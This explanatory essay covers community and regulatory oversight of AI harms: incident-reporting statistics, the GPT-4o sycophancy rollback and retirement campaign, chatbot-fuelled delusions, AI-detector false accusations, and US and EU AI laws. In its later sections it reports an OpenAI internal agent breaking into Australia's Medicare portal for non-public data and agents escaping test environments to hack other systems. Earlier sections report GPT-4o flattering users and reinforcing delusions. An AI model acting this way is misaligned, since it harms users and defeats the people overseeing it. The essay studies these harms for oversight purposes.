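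NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others who work in aviation. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues explain in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that such systems can cover near misses as well as actual harm. With a chatbot, a near miss might be a boy ignoring a reply that encourages him to hurt himself. His mother could report it before another child acts on similar advice. But most chatbot users have seen only their own conversations, so they may be less able than pilots to tell when something is abnormal.

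AI incident databases already exist, but they can't show how often one chatbot gives dangerous advice. The AI Incident Database invites the public to submit any event that might qualify. Most entries in such databases come from news stories, and they can involve any AI system. One entry is about police in New Orleans using facial recognition software that the city had banned, which is a complaint about the police more than the software. Researchers can count such stories by type, but the total depends on what journalists cover. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty in this kind of reporting is unavoidable.

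A single saved conversation is enough to prove some faults. Stanford HAI describes a proposal for a central clearing house that would publicise known flaws and track developers' efforts to fix them, since a flaw in one system often exists in others. Combining reports is more useful when no single report shows that anything is wrong.

Anyone setting up a reporting system has to decide which events to collect, what information to ask for, who may or must report, and who sees the results, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Gailmard and colleagues warn that vague or very broad requirements can discourage reporting or bring in many poor reports. They would make reporting compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary.

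### A running score

Suppose a charity collects reports of harmful replies from one chatbot, and 10% of the chatbot's users are aged 13 to 15. If the chatbot harms these teenagers no more than other users, and everybody is equally willing to report, about 10% of the reports should come from them. A higher share might mean that the chatbot harms them more, or it might be chance.

If the charity tested each week's reports separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

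A sequential test avoids this problem by letting the charity check after every report while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm fixed. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, describe one that works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, the charity keeps a running score that starts at 1:

- If a report comes from a 13- to 15-year-old, multiply the score by 2.8.
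- If it comes from anyone else, multiply the score by 0.8.
- If the score reaches 20, raise the alarm.

The score starts at 1. Each report from a young teenager multiplies it by 2.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the first four reports come from a young teenager, two adults and another young teenager, the score goes to 2.8, 2.24, 1.79 and then 5.02. When 10% of reports come from young teenagers, the score stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.

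Now suppose that 30% of the reports come from the group. Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions, so it is easy to work out the typical growth per report:

0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.153

The score has to grow from 1 to 20 to trigger the alarm. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, this takes about 20 reports (3.0 / 0.153), though chance can make it sooner or later.

An example with 1,000 charities shows why false alarms are rare. Each charity watches a different chatbot that doesn't have the fault and starts with a score of 1, so the scores add up to 1,000, and on average the total stays there. A charity stops and raises an alarm when its score reaches 20. If more than 50 charities stopped, their scores alone would add up to more than 1,000, and the others couldn't offset this because no score can fall below zero. So on average at most 50 of the 1,000, or 5%, will raise a false alarm,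 however long they continue. Mathematicians call this Ville's inequality.

A charity that watches ten groups has ten chances of a false alarm. To account for this, it can keep a separate score for each group and raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 200. Each group then has at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm across all ten is at most 5%. Because ln 200 is about 5.3, the alarm for a group that sends 30% of the reports takes about 35 reports, roughly 15 more than if the charity watched only that group.

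The full test is more cautious. The multipliers change as reports come in, and the administrator can ask whether a group exceeds its expected share by some chosen factor, such as two. The test assumes that the administrator knows each group's share of users. In its basic form it also assumes that reports arrive independently of one another. To conclude that a group suffers more harm, as opposed to merely sending more reports, the administrator needs a further assumption about how readily its members report:

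share of reports / share of users = relative harm × relative readiness to report

If a group sends 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its members report at most 1.25 times as readily as the average, it must suffer at least 1.4 times the average harm.

### Trying the test on real data

Dai and colleagues first tried the test on COVID-19 vaccines, which raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. They went through the myocarditis reports in VAERS in the order they arrived, checking whether any of 29 age and sex groups had more than twice its expected share of reports. They allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which would have been on 23 March 2021, before published studies confirmed the pattern.

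However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, and they tested only reports that mentioned it. In early 2021, somebody would have had to pick it out from all the other possible side effects. This was feasible because doctors had already begun to publish cases, but it means the test confirmed and sharpened a suspicion that other people had raised.

The second trial used real American mortgage applications from 2019 and simulated reports. The harm was being refused a loan despite having healthy finances, and the researchers monitored 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. In one simulation, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. The test needed an average of 638 reports to flag a group, and the first groups it flagged suffered the harm 70% more often than average. In another, applicants with the worst finances complained most, so most complaints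 weren't about this harm. The test still flagged groups that suffered it 65% more often than average, and it needed only 403 reports. Flagging a group early is therefore not a sign of good evidence. A quicker, approximate version of the test did worse with these misleading complaints, and at one setting the groups it flagged first suffered only 5% more harm than average.

Neither trial involved a chatbot, and this test would probably have missed the GPT-4o update. The test compares groups with each other, so a fault that affects everyone equally doesn't make any group stand out. To catch such a fault, an administrator has to compare new reports with earlier ones.

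*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about the product. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. A sequential test for growth in the therapy posts would have raised an alert on 29 October 2024, six months before the rollback.

That result also depends on hindsight, because the researchers chose to track therapy after seeing how important it became. When they used categories that a computer had derived from the forum's first 16 weeks, the test never raised an alert. A similar test would have flagged growing gratitude towards ChatGPT at about the same time, and few people would have taken that for a warning. A post about therapy also doesn't necessarily describe harm. Of the therapy posts that weren't also about companionship, 20%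 told a personal story of ChatGPT having a positive effect, compared with 1.8% of all posts. An alert like this would have given OpenAI reason to investigate but not to withdraw the model.

Faults introduced by an update can also take longer to detect. In the simplified example, the score tends to fall while nothing is wrong, and after 50 ordinary reports it would typically be about 0.0075. If an update then introduced a fault, the alarm would take about 52 more reports instead of 20. The Reddit study's method allows the administrator to restart the test whenever a new model comes out, although each restart brings a new risk of a false alarm. An outsider would need to know about the update to restart the test at the right time, and OpenAI admits that it didn't proactively announce the April update.

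### Who reports and who stays silent

The biggest weakness of all these methods is that they measure reports, and people differ in how readily they report. The running score can't distinguish a group that suffers more from a group that complains more. In the example with 10% of users, four different situations give only two results:

| Harm to the group, compared with other users | Readiness to report | Share of reports | Alarm |
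|---|---|---|---|
| The same | The same | 10% | At most a 5% chance, ever |
| Nearly four times as much | The same | 30% | After about 20 reports |
| The same | Nearly four times as high | 30% | After about 20 reports |
| Nearly four times as much | About a quarter as high | 10% | At most a 5% chance, ever |

People who care deeply about something complain about it more, so their share of the complaints is a poor guide to their share of the use. Dai and colleagues found that after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints about its successor on a Reddit forum involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT. In OpenAI's own data, about 2% of messages concerned companionship and emotional matters.

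Readiness to report problems with AI in schools could follow the pattern of collective efficacy in Chicago, which was lowest in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Parents at a well-organised school may send many reports about a homework app while parents at a poorer school, whose children use the same app, send none. An administrator who relied on these reports would then help the school that needed it less. A campaign that encourages people to report problems can also make a system look worse than before, as happened with crime in Brooklyn Park.

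An administrator can allow for some of this by requiring a bigger imbalance. If the charity thinks that young teenagers might report up to twice as readily as the average user, it could sound the alarm only on evidence that their share of reports is above 20%. With multipliers suited to that question (1.5 for a report from the group and 0.875 for any other), a group sending 30% of the reports would set off the alarm after about 106 reports instead of 20. This makes a false alarm less likely, but it leaves more children exposed while the reports come in.

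Organised campaigns are harder to allow for. In the simplified example, three reports in a row from the group are enough to raise the alarm at the start, because 2.8³ is about 22. A rival company could easily fake three reports from teenagers. Honest reports aren't always independent either. If one mother shares a screenshot in a WhatsApp group and 30 parents report it, the charity has 30 reports of one conversation. Asking for the original conversation and checking a sample of reports would help with both problems, but would also make reporting more work and expose more of a child's private life.

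The charity may also be wrong about who uses the chatbot. Only the company knows how many users it has, and even the company can't be sure of their ages when teenagers register as adults. If the charity believed that 10% of users were aged 13 to 15, but they really made up 20% of users and sent 20% of the reports, the score would drift upwards. The alarm would eventually sound, typically after about 110 reports, even though these teenagers were no more likely to be harmed than other users. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the charity starts with the right figure for the group's share of users.

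The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the group suffers badly and nothing happens. The people in most trouble may be the least likely to report it. A man who believes a chatbot has chosen him for a mission sees nothing to report, and neither does the boy who loves his AI girlfriend. Dai and colleagues would also let relatives report, but relatives can report only what they see or hear about.

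OpenAI has since made an estimate that doesn't depend on anyone complaining. After August 2025, its safety team examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these symptoms, and most of these people may never have been harmed by using it. But an outside charity couldn't have made even this rough estimate, because OpenAI holds the conversations.

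## When a community defends a harmful system or accuses the wrong person

*Neighborhoods and violent crime* describes collective efficacy as including a willingness to step in "on behalf of the common good". The theory therefore assumes that members want roughly the same things and will act against whatever threatens them. The Chicago survey asked residents whether their neighbours shared the same values, but not what those values were. Members of an online forum who trusted one another and expected each other to act would score highly even if they were acting to keep a harmful chatbot running.

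### Neighbours who shield offenders

Mary Pattillo-McCoy found that close ties in the Chicago neighbourhood where she lived made drug and gang crime harder to remove. In a 1998 article, she described how long-standing ties also helped residents keep an eye on teenagers and run local organisations. But the gang members and drug dealers belonged to the same families and circles of friends.

Browning, Feinberg and Dietz (2004), in *Paradox of Social Organization*, tested a similar idea across Chicago by combining the neighbourhood survey with census data and homicide records. Higher collective efficacy went with less violence, but the link weakened as neighbours socialised more and exchanged more favours. A simplified model with invented numbers, where ties are in standard deviations from the city average, would be:

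effect of efficacy on violence = −0.3 + 0.1 × ties

Where ties are one standard deviation below average, the effect is −0.4. Where they are one above, it is −0.2, or half as strong.

Browning (2009), in *Illuminating the Downside of Social Capital*, uses the term "negotiated coexistence" for the way offenders and other residents come to depend on each other as they exchange favours. A woman whose neighbour sells drugs but also repairs her car could lose that help if she rings the police. The 2004 results consistently supported this account, but they came from the same survey as the original finding about collective efficacy, so they are not an independent check.

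People can depend on an AI system too, and they don't have to know each other to defend it.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. It had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that April. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work to a newer model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

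The campaign continued long after that first success. Many of the later events in this table come from *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 量子位.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What campaigners asked for |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users | Bring it back |
| September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during emotional conversations | Stop replacing the model we chose |
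| January and February 2026 | Announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT and carried it out on 13 February | Keep it, or release its weights |
| July 2026 | Did not respond | Release its weights, or at least promise not to delete them |

The main petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, while a petition to release its weights for research had 472. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power could run GPT-4o without OpenAI.

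OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that could be several hundred thousand people. Campaigners replied that the figure was artificially low because free users couldn't select GPT-4o, and ChatGPT kept moving paying users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, written by about 6,270 accounts, or roughly ten posts each. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% called for access to the model. Among posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with GPT-4o, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies. These shares are rough because GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu has so far compared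 only its sorting of reasons with a human reader's, on a sample of 200.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. Lai argues that taking away people's choice helped turn private grief into a collective protest about rights. About half of the posts that described the change as forced also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. But only 31 posts described the change as forced, and saying that a company "forced" a change on you is already close to talking about rights.

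Critics saw the attachment itself as a symptom of harm. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, a critic named Terre argues that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that it had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) similarly suggests that research on attachment could explain the campaign as grief rather than a rational assessment of what the newer models lacked. More seriously, seven lawsuits in November 2025 accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations.

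Terre's argument is too broad, because it would also count people's protests over the closure of a good library against the library. Some of GPT-4o's users had ordinary reasons for wanting it. In a post on X that Lai quotes, one who used it as a partner in a creative business wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Some autistic users relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words, according to a Forbes report that 量子位 cites.

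Users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o could speak only from their own conversations. A woman it had comforted through a depression could not tell whether it was feeding a stranger's delusions, and people it had badly harmed were unlikely to join the campaign. The posts are good evidence that some people valued the model, but not that it was safe. Comparing how its heaviest users fared before and after its retirement would help more than either side's argument.

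The dispute over switching models is harder to judge. In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT was answering emotional messages with a different model from the one they had selected. OpenAI had announced such a system earlier that month, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly confirmed that it was a safety measure. This everyday audit succeeded, since users detected a change in the system and got an explanation. But many then wanted OpenAI to stop the switching. If a boy tells GPT-4o that he wants to die, his mother might be glad that a more cautious model answers.

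### What companion communities value

Communities of AI companion users describe benefits that a worried parent might not expect. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. About a quarter described clear benefits, such as feeling less lonely, while roughly one in ten mentioned emotional dependence. Wu recounts a 2021 study in which Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 users of the companion app Replika and found that the relationships could be rewarding and improve users' sense of well-being.

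These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but people who enjoy their companions are more likely to join such a forum and stay. Somebody who comes to regret the relationship may leave. The posts therefore can't show how often AI companions help or harm people, and they offer little evidence about a 15-year-old, whose judgement and circumstances differ from an adult's.

Members also spend much of their time complaining about the products. *Technically Love* (2026) sorted 3,292 Reddit posts about companion AI by subject:

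- Technical problems, such as bugs and failed logins: 31%
- Company rules, censorship and changes to models: 26%
- Members' own behaviour and its consequences, including coping and addiction: 17%
- Romantic or affectionate relationships with AI: 6%

In one sense, these users watch the system more closely than most parents can, because they use it every day and quickly notice when it changes. But some of the changes they object to are limits on sexual role-play, which other people would call safeguards. According to research that Lai reviews, users experienced Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as the death of their companion. A company that treated every complaint from such a forum as evidence of harm might remove the protections that parents want.

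### The Human Line Project

Other users have organised because chatbots harmed them. Etienne Brisson, a young Canadian businessman, started the Human Line Project in 2025 after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital. Brisson messaged about 25 people who had described similar experiences on Reddit. Around ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospitalisations, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). That article reports that the support group has about 200 members, while The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports about 400.

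Allan Brooks, one of its founding members, is a recruiter from Ontario who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered mathematics that could break encryption. His certainty weakened when the authorities he warned didn't respond, and it collapsed when a response from Google's Gemini described the idea as impossible. He then told his story to *The New York Times*. A man in New York State, whom Michigan Public calls James, read the story and recognised himself in it. At the time, he was still trying to rescue from OpenAI what he thought was a conscious being.

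James's friends knew he was excited about an AI project, but not how far it had gone. He learned what was happening to him from a stranger who had experienced the same thing. A scattered community of users has this advantage over a family, which may never have seen such a case.

The group offers online chat and video meetings to former users and their relatives, and its moderators make clear that they don't provide therapy. Futurism reports that the moderators and other members say they have helped several people on the verge of a breakdown avoid one. This is encouraging, but it is the group's own account, and it includes no comparison with people who didn't get such help.

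*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses conversations from 19 people, some of them recruited through the Human Line Project. According to The Hustle's summary, the hallmarks of these spirals included chatbots encouraging users' grandiose beliefs and using affectionate language. The researchers had sought people with harmful experiences, so the logs can show how a delusion develops but not how many users develop one.

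Even this community disagrees about chatbots. People who have just come out of a delusion sometimes still speak with reverence about their bot, which can upset a man whose marriage ended over one. James values these arguments because ChatGPT rarely disagreed with him. But the group began vetting people after defenders of AI trolled its early meetings. Vetting protects vulnerable members, but it also keeps out some of the people most likely to challenge the group's view.

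A man who begins to wonder whether his chatbot really loves him could get very different advice depending on which of two communities he finds first, even if both are kind and their members trust each other.

### Two meanings of "human control"

Communities can also appear to agree because they use the same words. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two Reddit forums about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Members of r/openclaw run agents on their own computers, while members of r/moltbook discuss Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch. The study covers 698 threads from about a week in early 2026, when both forums had just become active.

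Users of both forums were concerned with human control. On r/openclaw, this meant limiting what an agent could do, for instance through permissions and ways to undo its mistakes. On r/moltbook, users were more concerned with whether they could trust what an agent posted, whether a human was behind it, and who was responsible.

The difference is plausible, but the statistics support it less well than they seem to. A computer grouped the threads into three topics according to the words they used, and one researcher labelled each topic. This method classed 55% of r/openclaw threads and 20% of r/moltbook threads as being about human control, yet "control" is not among the ten most typical words of any topic. The numbers show convincingly that the two forums discussed different things, as expected, since one is largely for technical help. The claim that they meant different things by "human control"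 depends much more on the researchers' reading of the threads.

The same confusion could easily arise at a school meeting. One mother might use "human control" of a homework app to mean that a teacher approves what it sends, while another uses it to mean that her son understands the app isn't a person. They could both vote for a policy requiring "human control" and discover their disagreement only when something went wrong.

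### Accusing the wrong person

A community can agree on a sensible rule and still punish somebody who hasn't broken it. Teachers who want pupils to do their own work often turn to AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds the words. If the model gives each of N words a probability p, then:

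perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. At one in 50, it would be 50. AI models tend to choose likely words, so a detector treats low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people who write in a second language may also stick to common words, and the detector may mistake their writing for AI text.

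In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays, and about one in five was flagged by all seven. They wrongly flagged hardly any essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%.

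Some newer detectors are much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the best commercial detector they tested wrongly flagged almost no human writing, while an open-source one made far too many mistakes to be usable. They tested texts such as news articles and reviews rather than school essays, so a school can't assume that its detector will be as accurate on its pupils' work. Turnitin, whose software many schools and universities use, has reported a false accusation rate below 1% for whole documents in which it finds substantial AI writing.

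If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a pupil who honestly writes 20 essays has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of being flagged at least once. In practice the errors won't be independent, because a pupil's style changes slowly. Most pupils may never be falsely flagged, while a few with unusually plain prose set off the detector repeatedly. A teacher could easily take the second flag as confirmation of the first, even though both come from the same mistake.

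Wrongful accusations have harmed students. In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them, though it could not reliably tell. He withheld grades based on its replies. The university later cleared several students, while one admitted to using ChatGPT. In 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student it had accused after Turnitin's software flagged his essay.

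Writers and artists face similar suspicion, sometimes when no one has used detection software. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that freelance writers had lost work because clients trusted AI detectors. In December 2022 a moderator of Reddit's r/Art banned the illustrator Ben Moran for posting a picture that looked AI-generated. Moran offered to show the working files, but the moderator replied that the picture looked too much like AI even if it was hand-painted, and advised Moran to change style. Under the neighbourhood theory, a community should have a clear rule and someone willing to enforce it. The forum had both but gave the accused no fair way to answer.

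These cases became known because the accused disputed the accusation or went to the press, so they can't show how common such mistakes are. A school can make fewer of these mistakes by treating a flag as a reason to talk to the pupil. Asking her to explain her argument or show earlier drafts gives an innocent pupil a chance to clear herself, though a nervous one may explain her own essay badly. Wikipedia's editors chose safer evidence when they based speedy deletion on signs such as references to books that don't exist.

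### Which families and schools can keep watch

Informal oversight takes time, and some families have much less to spare. A mother who works nights can't easily attend a school meeting about chatbots or sit with her son while he uses one. Sampson's *What Community Supplies* describes how neighbourhoods differ greatly in resources and how problems such as crime and poor health cluster in the same places. Chicago's most disadvantaged neighbourhoods also tended to have the lowest collective efficacy. If oversight of AI follows the same pattern, the families already dealing with the most problems will get the least help from their neighbours.

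There is less evidence about AI, but it suggests the same pattern. In the Pew survey, parents in the poorest households were less likely than other parents to have talked to their teenager about chatbots. RAND found less guidance on AI in high-poverty schools. The English schools where many families signed a smartphone pact had relatively few pupils on free school meals. The pact was about phones, and RAND's figures are old, so neither shows how large the gap in AI oversight is now.

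Income is also a poor guide to whether any one family has had such a conversation. Even in better-off households, more than four in ten parents had not reported one. A school that offered help only to its poorest families would miss many others, and might make the families it approached feel accused.

Time and money are easier to measure than stability and trust. The neighbourhood research gives reason to expect that when pupils often change schools, parents have fewer chances to get to know each other, and recent arrivals may not be in the class WhatsApp group where a warning appears. But the surveys of AI use don't include questions about whether parents trust one another or would pass on a warning. A school could find out fairly easily by adding both questions to its next survey, provided it also reached parents who don't read English or rarely answer its emails.

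Even communities that organise successfully can run short of money. Brisson has funded the Human Line Project with money from his earlier businesses, and told The Hustle that he could keep it going for perhaps another year and a half. People who are falsely accused also have unequal means to defend themselves, and a student with determined parents and a lawyer may get the accusation removed from his record. A pupil whose parents speak little English is more likely to trigger some detectors, and her parents may find it harder to challenge the result.

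## What regulation can do that communities cannot

Parents, pupils and users can act only on harm that one of them notices, and they usually have to persuade a company to fix it. The legal powers of regulators and courts matter most when nobody outside the company could notice the harm.

### A breach that no user could have seen

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. It had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, but it retrieved both public and non-public data from Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

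No parent, pupil or ChatGPT user could have noticed the breach, because the agent wasn't a public product. OpenAI documented it only after its security team reviewed billions of old test and training runs. The team had a record of the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days after that, by emailing a public tip-off address run by the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff found the email a day and a half later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

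OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) reports that he also complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the incident.

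A legal deadline would have removed some of this delay. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to tell the government by 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had a record of the breach, or ensured that the agency read its inbox.

### Making companies report what they know

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI companies to disclose this kind of information. The laws apply to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state.

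| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after grounds to believe it happened | 72 hours after grounds to believe it happened |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
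| Who can take the company to court under the law | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have only 24 hours in all three states. The definition of an incident is also the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers four situations:

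- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about. This means that a single incident, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

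Based on the published facts, the Medicare breach fits none of these. It was an unsupervised cyberattack, but it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The American laws probably would not have required OpenAI to report it to anyone, let alone to Australia. A chatbot that encouraged one boy to kill himself might not count either, unless a court decided that the company had lost control of it.

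The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and a single death counts as a serious incident if an AI system led to it, even indirectly.

Under all three American state laws, a mother can report a critical safety incident. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review hers. She also has to explain why the incident qualifies, which is hard without the company's records. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a way for people to contact them, but these laws don't oblige them to answer.

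The public will learn little from the incidents that companies do report, because the reports are exempt from public records laws and officials will produce only a yearly summary that leaves out names. Some of this secrecy is justified, since details of a security hole could help attackers. But the secrecy also keeps parents from checking whether the company had already reported a fault they complained about.

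Employees may be a better source of information than companies or parents. An employee might have known about a Medicare breach in August, for example. SB 53 and the Illinois law protect staff who work on these risks if they warn officials of a serious danger, but the New York law does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### Inspecting a system and ordering a change

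When the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT's alerts didn't reach parents, OpenAI replied that the parental controls may not have been active yet. Outsiders couldn't settle the argument because OpenAI held the account records. An inspector with access to those records could have checked when the controls became active on each account and what the software did with each message.

Illinois comes closest to this in the United States. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the job, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

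The state receives the redacted copy too, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full one (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor checks only whether the developer has met the law's transparency rules and followed its own framework for catastrophic risks, so a company could pass every year even if its chatbot handled suicidal teenagers badly.

California's SB 53 does not require audits, although an earlier draft would have required them from 2030. The state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analyzing an earlier version, said the bill took a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the final law with ten principles and finds only partial or vague agreement.

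The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. The AI Act lets it proceed in steps:

1. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
3. It can ask the provider to obey the law or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
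4. It can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

The difference in fines is large. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million, the maximum Californian fine for one violation, about every 53 minutes. Three per cent of its turnover is $300 million, or 11 days' revenue. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

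probability of being caught × size of the fine > gain from breaking the rule

If hiding an incident would save a company $5 million and the company has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $50 million to deter it. A $1 million fine may deter more than this calculation suggests because companies also care about their reputation and private lawsuits, but the incident can only damage a company's reputation or lead to a lawsuit if somebody finds out about it.

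Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts such testing as research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, even the strongest of these laws wouldn't cover an internal agent like the one that broke into Medicare.

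### Rules closer to daily life

The frontier laws are mostly about disasters. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, and its requirements are closer to what worries parents. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), a company may not run such a chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

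If the company knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to tell them they are talking to AI, to remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and to take reasonable measures against sexual material. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In this respect, SB 243 gives a family more power than any of the three frontier laws does.

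Much depends on what "knows" means. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that a user was 13, but the account stayed in adult mode. A court would have to decide whether those replies show that OpenAI knew the user's age.

From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. That number alone won't show whether a chatbot is getting safer, since it can rise because more people use the chatbot.

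California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It requires independent child-safety audits, risk assessments, parental controls, and measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), a child may use a companion chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Because these limits apply by default, they protect children whose parents have never heard of the law.

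The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that don't.

Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager who campaigned for the Take It Down Act, was 14 when a classmate made fake nudes of her. Her mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them, and Senator Ted Cruz says the company did so soon after he intervened. The Act is meant to get every family the same response without a senator's help.

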